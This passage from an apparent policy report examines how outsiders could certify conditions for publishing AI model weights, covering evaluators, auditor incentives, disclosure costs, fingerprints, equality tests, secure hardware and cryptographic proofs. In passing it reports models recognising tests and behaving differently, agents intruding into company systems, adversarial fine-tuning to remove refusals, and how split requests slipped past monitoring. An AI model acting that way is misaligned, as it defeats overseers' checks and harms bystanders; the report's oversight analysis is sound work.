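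Separate tests that agree can be more convincing than a single jointly signed result. CAISI and AISI each ran their own cyber tests on GLM-5.2, and CAISI's combined score and AISI's short tasks gave about the same lag. The British result makes it harder to believe that CAISI underrated a Chinese competitor, as Z.ai's supporters might suspect. It would not persuade someone who regards the two governments as allies with the same interests.

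People who distrust the institutes that signed a parity comparison could at least have an institute they do trust rerun the open model's half, if the signers published their tasks, prompts and spending limits with the result. The withheld model's score would still have to come from an institute that the developer lets test the model, and no American company is likely to give a Chinese state body that access.

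## Private evaluators and auditors as certifiers

Private organisations already test unreleased models, so a developer that wanted a certifier outside government could turn to one it has worked with before. Thinking Machines let four such organisations examine Inkling before it published the weights. A private certifier also takes no orders from a ministry, which may reassure users abroad. But the developer usually chooses the certifier and decides what it sees, and sometimes pays it.

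### Testing, reviewing and vouching

An outside organisation can run its own tests on a model, review the developer's tests, or give a formal opinion that a developer's claim is true. A certificate is a formal opinion, and the tests and reviews supply evidence for it.

FAR.AI and Apollo Research ran their own tests on Inkling. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tests models for OpenAI. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge benchmarks, a launch candidate of that model beat every model SecureBio had tested before. Such tests can supply the withheld model's score for a parity condition. The methods are still young. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which FAR.AI lists among its research, describes 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open models.

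A reviewer reads the developer's methods and results and may never run the model. METR (2025), a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, did such a review for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It notes that the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, calls this a methodology review. METR also runs its own tests. Its progress report (2025) lists capability evaluations of four models, including gpt-oss-120b.

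Auditors routinely issue formal opinions on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture. The closest example in AI may be METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR used both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

| Job | Example | What it adds to a certificate |
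|---|---|---|
| Running tests | FAR.AI and Apollo Research on Inkling | The withheld model's score |
| Reviewing the developer's tests | METR on gpt-oss-120b | Reasons to trust or doubt the developer's own results |
| Giving an opinion on a claim | METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | The finding itself |

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025. Beforehand, it asked whether an attacker could train the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own framework requires stronger safeguards, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI had not promised to release the weights if a stated condition was met, but a certifier could have been asked to answer both questions.

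*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate these risks with adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained one variant to search the web and solve biology problems and another on hacking exercises. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger its framework tracks, because it judged the model to be far from the framework's High level in that area.

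Overall, the variants scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored below the human expert median of 42% on one of the biology tests, which has 108 questions about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The comparison with open models was closer. SecureBio tested the biology variant and found it generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time, by about three to five points. After SecureBio had finished, two more open models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss-120b itself and concluded that they had become competitive with the fine-tuned version. If OpenAI had promised to publish the weights once open models caught up, SecureBio's results would have suggested that gpt-oss-120b still had a small lead,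 and only OpenAI's own tests would have indicated that the condition was met. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so its comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss-120b added, which is an error on the cautious side.

OpenAI also summarised SecureBio's work differently in two documents. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, while the model card reports that it stayed below o3 in reliability and depth. Both may be accurate, since an average score and a judgement of depth measure different things, but readers would get a different impression of SecureBio's findings depending on which document they read.

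#### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that it had put through the same kind of training. It also held a one-hour question session. The reviewers commented on this trial run, and OpenAI took their comments into account when it later ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b.

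METR reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited comments on safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. Zhang recommends fixing such assumptions about the attacker before testing begins, as medical researchers fix their analysis plans before a trial.

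#### What OpenAI adopted

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, by OpenAI's count, and it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, wrote a new test of that skill with questions that had never been online, and separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It declined three urgent recommendations:

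- Giving every test the benefit of several attempts with the best one chosen. OpenAI expected little further gain.
- Dropping the test with 108 questions from its risk criteria, because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI thought that this would leave a gap.
- Estimating how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered most of these test questions.

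METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as urgent. It judges that OpenAI carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other. METR writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's also leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent, which is impossible, so the two organisations must have counted some items differently. Any certificate that depends on whether a developer "addressed the reviewers' concerns" would need to specify who does the counting.

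The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly met matters most for certification. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had registered thresholds internally in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could judge whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not check the results against the thresholds.

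#### Whether a reviewer could have stopped the release

None of the reviewers had that power. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company decided to publish. METR states that it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published on the day of the release, gave wider access and American leadership in AI as reasons for releasing the model and did not mention the outside review.

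A reviewer who disagreed could still have objected in public, but METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's check, but it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The post appeared on 23 October, 79 days after the weights were released, so an objection in it could have informed only later decisions.

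The reviewers improved OpenAI's tests, as OpenAI had asked. To certify a release condition, they would have needed to know the threshold beforehand, see the results for the final model, and be free to publish a finding while the weights were still private.

### Which models get outside scrutiny

OpenAI's tests were unusually thorough for an open model. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers still rely mostly on evaluation practices designed for closed models. They propose four criteria for evaluation in proportion to the risks particular to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one met all four criteria and most met none.

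That review ended before the release of Inkling, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so practice may have improved since. But in most of those 37 cases, a certifier that planned to rely on the developer's own tests would have found few usable results and would have had to run tests itself, at greater cost.

Not every model deserves that expense. Tse and colleagues would set the effort by comparing a release with the best closed models:

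| Position of the model | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive evaluation before release, a third-party audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standard evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community |

The idea is sensible, since a weak model can add little risk whatever its auditors miss. But the proposal sets no numerical boundary between the levels, so somebody has to decide which level a model belongs to. That decision requires the same comparison as a parity condition, with the same opportunities to choose a convenient test. The company that co-wrote the framework also has an interest in where the boundaries fall. One measurement in October 2026 put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, and a model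 that far behind would probably not need a third-party audit.

A promise to release later complicates the scheme further. Suppose a developer launches the best model in the world and promises to publish its weights once an open model matches it. By then, newer closed models will probably have overtaken it, so it will no longer be in the only group that Tse and colleagues want audited. Leaving it out makes sense if the audit is about danger, but it should still need a certificate, because its deployment record is no easier to check once it has fallen behind.

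Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change, and they count a change in the mode of release as one. Under that rule, an evaluation of a model offered only through the developer's servers would not carry over to the publication of its weights. They think an audit of an open model needs full access to the weights.

### Who chooses the certifier and who pays

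A developer that can pick its certifier can keep asking until one agrees. Suppose a condition has not been met, and each of five evaluators would wrongly certify it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one certifies it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A developer that consults all five and publishes only a favourable report therefore raises the chance of a false certification from 10% to 41%. Similarly, a developer that wants to keep its weights private can publish only a refusal.

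Some evaluators protect their independence through their terms of work. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses whether it did so, and never lets payment depend on the result. It chooses its own methods and publishes its own reports alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. Developers see the report first and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. These terms build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. They are stronger than the terms METR had for gpt-oss, but the developer still decides whether to invite SecureBio back.

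Evaluators could get their funding from sources other than the developer whose model they assess. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR to evaluate advanced models before release, is funded mainly by a philanthropic grant from the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at the conference organisation TED. A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small. It would have the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. With a common fund, an evaluator would no longer lose income by disappointing one company. But the Forum belongs to the companies, so someone else would need to decide which evaluators receive the money.

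#### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, provides strong evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report. The state requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

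The reformed system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff checked the auditors' readings by remeasuring a random sample of the same emissions. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they visited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

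The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A developer that adopted only central payment, for example, could not expect the full effect. The experiment does show that if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the reports can be mostly wrong about violations, even when auditors measure something as concrete as dust.

AI auditing differs from the Gujarat case in ways that affect each part of the reform. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can test whether a leading model helps with biological weapons. If there are only three or four, the same auditors will keep auditing the same developers. Back-checks need a result that a second person can measure again. That is possible for the withheld model's score in a parity test, but a certifier's search through a year of logs for undiscovered harm is much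 harder to repeat.

Back-checks could, however, be far more frequent. Let G be what an auditor gains by pleasing the developer, L what it loses if a back-check exposes a false report, and *b* the probability of a back-check. The auditor does better by reporting honestly when *b*L > G. If one report in five is back-checked, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. Certificates for release conditions would be rare, perhaps a few a year, so a second team could check every one before the weights are released, and the loss would then only have to exceed the gain.

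The plants in the experiment also could not turn the back-checkers away, because the back-checkers had the regulator's authority. An AI developer making a voluntary promise can refuse a second tester unless the promise names a body to pick the certifier and guarantees access for whoever does the back-check. Developers may also want a condition to be met or unmet, whereas the plants all wanted to pass. This strengthens the case for random assignment and central payment, because neither depends on knowing which outcome the developer wants.

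### Mistakes by honest testers

An independent, experienced evaluator can still run a bad test. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models under contract, ran evaluations in 2026 in which models reached the systems of real companies. According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, had co-written an article in *Science* on how to decide whether an evaluation justifies the burden it puts on the developer.

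A test environment that lets a model reach the internet can distort a certificate as well as harm bystanders. During a hacking exercise, the model may find help online and score too high, or waste its attempts on an unrelated system and score too low. If this happens to only one of the two models in a parity test, the result reflects differences between the test environments as well as between the models.

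The risk is greater when a parity test is good in other respects, because a good test runs the withheld model without its filters. A certifier could place a harmless target outside the test network and confirm that nothing inside can reach it, then check again during the runs. It could also require the network logs before signing. The Claude intrusions went unnoticed for months, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that a test stayed contained.

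Test questions can leak too. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest to detect whether a model was trained on the questions. It gives developers only summary results, so that they can't tell which tasks to train for. It also publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports.

### How sure an auditor can be

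Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. The levels offer a common way to express how thorough an audit was, and the lowest two are concrete enough to compare with the release conditions.

An AAL-1 audit, which provides limited assurance, lasts from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of the model, can switch the filters on and off, and see its written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They also get safety documents, records of internal decisions, some training data, information on past incidents, and interviews with staff. An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and includes deeper access to the system, extensive unredacted internal documents, and some continuous monitoring.

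Judging by the materials it describes, METR's review of gpt-oss-120b fell short of AAL-1, the lowest proposed level, because METR had no access to the model as part of the review and had only a short meeting with researchers. SecureBio had a version to test but no general view of the company. Even good outside work can therefore fall short of AAL-1.

AAL-1 gives an auditor most of what they need to issue a parity certificate, most importantly the ability to turn off the filters. It does not require that the auditor be able to train the model further, so certifying a promise that compares models after adversarial fine-tuning would require more access. A clean-record certificate should require AAL-2 or above, because the information on past incidents at AAL-1 covers only what the developer has found.

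Timing is a practical obstacle. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, which is probably less time than even a short AAL-1 audit would take. A developer that wants its release certified has to bring in the auditor before it expects the condition to be met. For a parity condition, the audit could start when an open model comes within, say, ten points, and end with the final comparison.

Accountants who give limited assurance usually report that nothing came to their attention to suggest that a statement is wrong. This doesn't give the probability that a release condition holds, which the certifier has to compare with its threshold. An auditor applying a 90% threshold would have to state what it searched, how likely that search was to find a problem, and what it concluded, because the label "AAL-1" doesn't provide those details.

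### What new rules and commitments add

Two Californian bills, as they stood in 2025, would help create a market for auditors. One of them, SB 813, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' efforts to reduce the risks of their models. A certificate would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. These organisations would have the staff and access to check a release condition, but their certificates under the bill would cover whether the developer manages risk acceptably. They would need a separate mandate to state that a parity or clean-record condition holds. The legal benefit also suits open weights poorly, because many of the safeguards that earned the certificate would stop working once people downloaded the model.

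AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. It would not specify what auditors examine, so it does not rule out audits of release conditions. The register would make it easier for the public to learn that an auditor had signed a bad certificate for another client, but it would do little to change who chooses and pays the auditor.

The White House accord goes further in one respect, because its signatories have already agreed to hire external auditors to examine their internal controls, meaning their procedures for managing their own risks. A company could include its release promises among those procedures, and the auditor could then confirm that someone keeps track of them and that a named executive decides when they fall due. For the auditor to also confirm that a release condition has been met, the company would have to add that task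 to the contract, and a parity condition would require a specialist tester. The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Of the arrangements considered here, this one suits a clean-record condition best, because evaluators who are present throughout the period could watch how the developer searches its logs, test its monitoring with staged requests, and learn of an incident when the staff do. Short visits can be inadequate, as METR found when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It had planned two days at OpenAI, but the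 data it received was too limited, and the company let it return twice.

Evaluators who spend a year among a company's staff, and hope to stay for another, may grow reluctant to embarrass the company. Rotating them and having someone other than the company pay them would reduce this pressure. The commitments to embed evaluators do not by themselves assign them to check a promise to publish weights, so a developer would have to give them that task and the right to announce the result. Otherwise, if release depended on twelve months without a serious intrusion and an evaluator found one in the eleventh month, the developer might be able to decide whether anyone else heard about it.

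## What developers would have to reveal

Developers hold most of the evidence that a certifier, whether a government institute or a private auditor, would need to verify parity and clean-record conditions. The table lists the minimum a developer would have to reveal for each condition, assuming that its promise already names the model, the threshold or deadline, and the place of publication.

| Release condition | Least evidence that lets an outsider check it | Who could see it | What would still rest on trust |
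|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A dated promise with the file's fingerprint, and a dated record by someone else that the file became available | Public | That customers were using the same file during the wait |
| Successor | Launch dates, and both models' scores on the same edition of a public index | Public; a certifier under confidentiality if the newer model is internal | That the developer has disclosed every newer model, including any it tested anonymously |
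| Parity | Access to the unfiltered model, the set-up behind the developer's best past results, and proof of which file ran | Certifier under confidentiality; the public can see the tasks afterwards and the open model's scores | That the set-up drew out the model's full ability, and that the developer did not keep the questions |
| Clean record | Searches of customer logs and internal runs, the incident file, and a record of which safeguards were on | Certifier under confidentiality; government only for secret intelligence about misuse | That nothing serious happened in unlogged traffic or where nobody was looking |

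Public evidence may not be enough to verify a successor condition, even when the successor is on sale. TechCentral.ie notes that Meta has given no performance data for Muse Wonder, the closed model it launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. Checking a promise that required the newer model to score higher would depend on someone else testing Muse Wonder or on Meta showing its own results to a certifier.

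### What each disclosure costs

Most obviously, developers would have to reveal trade secrets. To certify parity, an outsider needs weeks of access to an unfiltered model and to the prompts and tools that make it perform best, and a competitor would pay well for both. Under a successor condition, a developer may have to admit that a newer model exists before it is ready to announce it. A developer that really intends to publish has less to lose, since everyone will see the architecture and weights eventually. But it has not promised to reveal its training data, its methods or its next model.

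A clean-record check puts users' privacy at risk because the evidence consists of their conversations. The developer can limit this risk by keeping the logs on its own servers. The certifier writes the searches, the developer's staff run them, and the certifier reads only the flagged conversations, with names removed. The certifier then has to trust that the searches covered all the logs. It can test this by having suspicious conversations with the model beforehand, through ordinary accounts, and checking whether the searches return them. If it planted 50 such conversations and the developer left out a random tenth of its logs, the chance that the searches would return all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

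Disclosure also creates security risks. Each person or machine with a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from, and a theft would amount to publication before the condition was met. A stolen password to the unfiltered version would be nearly as bad while it worked. Testing on the developer's own servers avoids sending out copies, but the certifier then needs another way to confirm which model is answering.

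Finally, some findings would help attackers. Suppose a certifier reports that monitoring caught 45 of 50 staged requests for help with pathogens, but only 12 when the certifier split the same requests across several sessions. Anyone planning misuse would learn to split their requests. This information stays useful after the model's release because developers reuse safeguards. When Meta (2026) added a more powerful "Contemplating" mode to its Muse Spark model in June, it relied on its existing safeguards. The certifier can give these details to the developer and publish only the conclusion, though readers then have less reason to believe it.

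### Public disclosure alone: Muse Spark

A developer could avoid most of these arrangements by publishing its evidence and letting readers judge. But Meta published a lot about its Muse Spark model, and readers still could not tell why the company had changed its mind about open weights.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model, available outside the company only to selected partners in a private preview, although Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open-source future versions. Later that month Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and rated it "high risk" in that area. It rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards, which included training and filters that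 make the model refuse, systems that detect and deter persistent malicious users, and monitoring of suspicious users over time.

In May, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, reportedly said that safety concerns made the model unsuitable for open release. The April findings are consistent with that view, because monitoring ends once people run the weights themselves.

On 10 August, Meta promised to open the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta reportedly did not explain what had changed since May. Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, but this general argument for wide access applied equally in May.

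Meta released the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies them as version 1.2. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the news site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta gave that version extra safety training for use outside its own controls. Meta had by then launched version 1.3, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it would open those weights.

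Strictly, Meta did not contradict itself, because the file it published in October differs from the model it discussed in May. Several changes could explain the decision, and each would require different evidence.

- **The newer model was less dangerous.** A reader would need results for both versions on the same chemical and biological tests, without safeguards.
- **Safety training had replaced monitoring.** A reader would need the results after adversarial fine-tuning, since PyTorch announced tools for further training of the model on the day of the release.
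- **Open models had caught up.** A reader would need scores for named open models. Meta's April report compares Muse Spark with three open models but calls them only A, B and C. Model A trailed Muse Spark by 53.3 to 66.7 on obstacles to making chemical weapons, led by 56.3 to 50.0 on biological ones, and tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Someone could therefore have argued in April that release would add little risk, but nobody outside Meta could have rerun the comparison.
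- **Meta had changed its rules.** In April it assessed the model under its "Advanced AI Scaling Framework", and in October under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". A reader would need both texts and a list of any thresholds that had moved.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the thresholds for release in the company's framework. It refers to the model card for detailed results and describes a full evaluation report as "available soon", so readers could download the weights before they had that report.

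Even full scores would leave some doubt, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta followed up and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities or decisive for the launch. A certifier with access to the model can disguise or vary its tests, which is impossible with published scores alone.

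The information that developers must publish by law may not be what a verifier needs. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the document Meta published to meet this requirement 72 for transparency and 48 for usefulness; the best mark in its table was 100. Even a perfect summary would not help anyone judge whether the weights were safe to publish.

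Public disclosure works when readers can repeat the check. For example, anyone could compare the August promise with the October release and see that "a few weeks" had become more than nine. When readers cannot repeat the check, publication still commits the developer to a claim precise enough for others to contradict later, which gives the developer some reason to be careful.

### Showing that the tested model is the released one

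A certificate is worth little if the developer tests one model and publishes another. Comparing hashes, which act as digital fingerprints, can show whether the two models are the same. The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer finishes training and publishes the SHA-256 fingerprint of every file that makes up the model, with a date. Besides the weights, this includes the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
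2. The certifier computes the fingerprints on the machine that will run the test, checks that they match, and loads the model from those files.
3. The certifier runs the test and prints the fingerprints in its finding, along with the software, settings and any hidden instructions that came before the questions.
4. When the condition holds, the developer publishes the files.
5. Anyone can download them, compute the fingerprints again and compare.

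The first step is the cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can realistically make a second file with the same fingerprint, which would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or rebuild the weights from it. The second step is the easiest to skip, but without it a developer could commit to one model and answer the certifier's questions with another.

A commitment can also fix a threshold that a developer wants to keep private for now. OpenAI, which did not share its thresholds for gpt-oss-120b with METR, could have published a fingerprint of the document containing them and shown METR the document later. The developer would first need to add a long random number to the document. Otherwise, if the document contained only a percentage, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every plausible percentage and find the match.

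### Where fingerprints stop working

Harmless changes to a file also alter its fingerprint. Developers and users often split weights into differently sized files, rename parts of them, or convert them for another program. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take up about 1,632 gigabytes, but the two Apple computers Meta recommends for running the model at home have 1,024 gigabytes of memory in total. A version that fits must use about 10 bits per parameter or fewer. Unless Meta trained the model in such a compact format, the home version is a compressed copy with a different fingerprint, and it may behave slightly differently.

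The developer can publish a fingerprint for every official format, and the conversion program so that others can convert the original and get the same compressed file. A fingerprint of the weights themselves, taken in a fixed order regardless of how the files divide them, would still match after repackaging but not after compression. If most people will run the compressed version, the certifier should test that version as well.

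Some mismatches reflect real changes to the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before the release, so its fingerprint would not match that of version 1.2, which customers had been using. Comparing the fingerprints would show that the files differ, but not by how much, so a certifier would have to repeat the relevant tests on the final file. The change is especially awkward for a clean-record condition, because the record belongs to the earlier file.

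Fingerprints of the weights also don't cover the system around the model. The refusal rates in Meta's April report, including 98.0% on a set of dangerous biology requests, were measured on the deployed system, but most of its other results come from the model alone. Before the launch, outside testers found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant, Meta AI. Such fixes can be made without changing the weights. A certificate that includes refusal rates should state whether they were measured on the model alone or on the deployed system.

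### The Llama 4 leaderboard variant

When Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score earned by a different version. The score was 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and it put the model in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that it had used an experimental chat version optimised for conversation. People who downloaded the weights noticed that the leaderboard version wrote longer answers with far more emojis. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked about 32nd.

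LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed the policy. A rule that the advertised and released models must share a fingerprint would have exposed the difference between them on the first day, if LMArena had held the weights of the model it was testing. Leaderboards usually send questions to the developer's servers and receive only the answers.

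A parity condition based on a public leaderboard has the same weakness, because the developer could submit a poorly tuned version of its withheld model.

### Testing which model an API serves

An API is an interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. An outsider who has a set of weights can test whether an API is serving them. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times, because a model can give a different answer each time, and compares the two collections of answers. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy,

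MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the API, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the weights, E is an average, and *k* is a score for how similar two answers are. If both collections come from the same model, answers are as similar across the collections as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester shuffles the two collections together many times and recomputes the measure.

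Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this method with about ten answers per prompt. The test detected a range of alterations, such as compression, with a median success rate of 77.4%. They then examined 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In 11 cases, the answers differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

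If a test catches a particular substitution 77% of the time, three independent rounds would all miss it about 1% of the time. But if each round wrongly flags a service that made no substitution 5% of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 14% of the time. The certifier should therefore choose the number of rounds and the overall error rate before it starts.

While a model is withheld, only the developer and a certifier with access have the weights to compare. Outsiders can save dated answers from the API during that time and compare them with the answers the weights give after publication. This would help show whether customers were using the same weights, which a delay condition leaves open. Hidden instructions and filters can make the same weights answer differently, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, not proof that the weights differ. A match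 is not conclusive either, because a developer that recognises the test prompts can send them to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

### Evaluation inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program and files it loaded. This offers a way to run parity tests in the common case where the developer will not hand over its weights and the certifier does not want to hand over its questions.

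Both sides first inspect the testing program. The developer then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the certifier does the same with its questions. Each releases its decryption key only after the processor attests that it has loaded the agreed program. The program computes the weights' fingerprint, runs the test, outputs the fingerprint and the score, and erases the rest. Neither side sees what the other sent, and the signed result ties the score to the weights file. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind that ran standard safety benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model.

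Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that sealing the processor slowed typical requests by less than 7%. It barely slowed the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion parameters and was compressed to fit on one chip. Muse Spark Open would need at least 11 chips with the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, even at 8 bits per parameter, and all of the chips and the links between them would have to be sealed. Testing agents is harder still, because an agent needs tools and often a simulated network, which also have to be inside the seal.

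The method moves trust from the developer to the chip makers and whoever has the machine. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that taps a server's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000 and recovers secret signing keys, which can be used to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if it runs the test in its own data centre. The machine should therefore be somewhere that neither side controls alone.

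### Proofs that keep the weights private

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a cryptographic way to avoid trusting the hardware. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. For a parity test, the developer would prove that the weights behind a published commitment produced a given answer to a given question.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The system breaks the model's calculation into many small steps, proves that each follows from the previous ones, and ties the numbers in them to a commitment to the weights. The prototype worked on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Producing a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking one took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds.

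Liao and colleagues' comparison with a simpler proof shows how much the exact statement being proved matters. The simpler proof covered only the calculation, so it remained valid after each of six kinds of substitution in the details attached to a result, such as which request it answered. The full system rejected every substitution they tried. It still leaves out the step that turns raw text into tokens, and it reveals more than the proved statement because auditors receive some information about the weights that the public does not.

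The proof also covers a slightly altered model rather than the original, because the system first converts the model's arithmetic into whole numbers. The original and converted versions agreed on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases. For a parity condition with a five-point margin, a certifier would need to check that the conversion does not move the score by a large part of that margin.

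An earlier system, zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), produced a proof for a model of 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That would be acceptable for a test with a few hundred short answers, but not for tests of agents. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its cyber tests. Proving one such attempt would take nearly six days if the slowest case that Liao and colleagues report involved 1,024 tokens and proving time rose in proportion to length from there.

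| Method | What it can establish | Largest model in the work described here | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint comparison | The released file is the tested file | No practical limit | Reading the whole file once |
| Statistical test | An API's answers are consistent with given weights | 70 billion parameters | About ten answers per prompt |
| Secure hardware | A given file produced a given score | 70 billion, compressed | Under 7% extra time for typical requests |
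| Cryptographic proof | Committed weights produced a given output | 13 billion | Minutes per short answer |

Several of these figures date from 2024, and newer systems may handle larger models. Muse Spark Open is still about 63 times the size of the largest model in the last row. It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so the calculation that has to be proved might be only about three times as large, but the commitment would have to cover all 816 billion. For now, a certifier of a leading model would have to rely on fingerprints it computes itself, and on secure hardware if the model fits.

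### What everyone can check after publication

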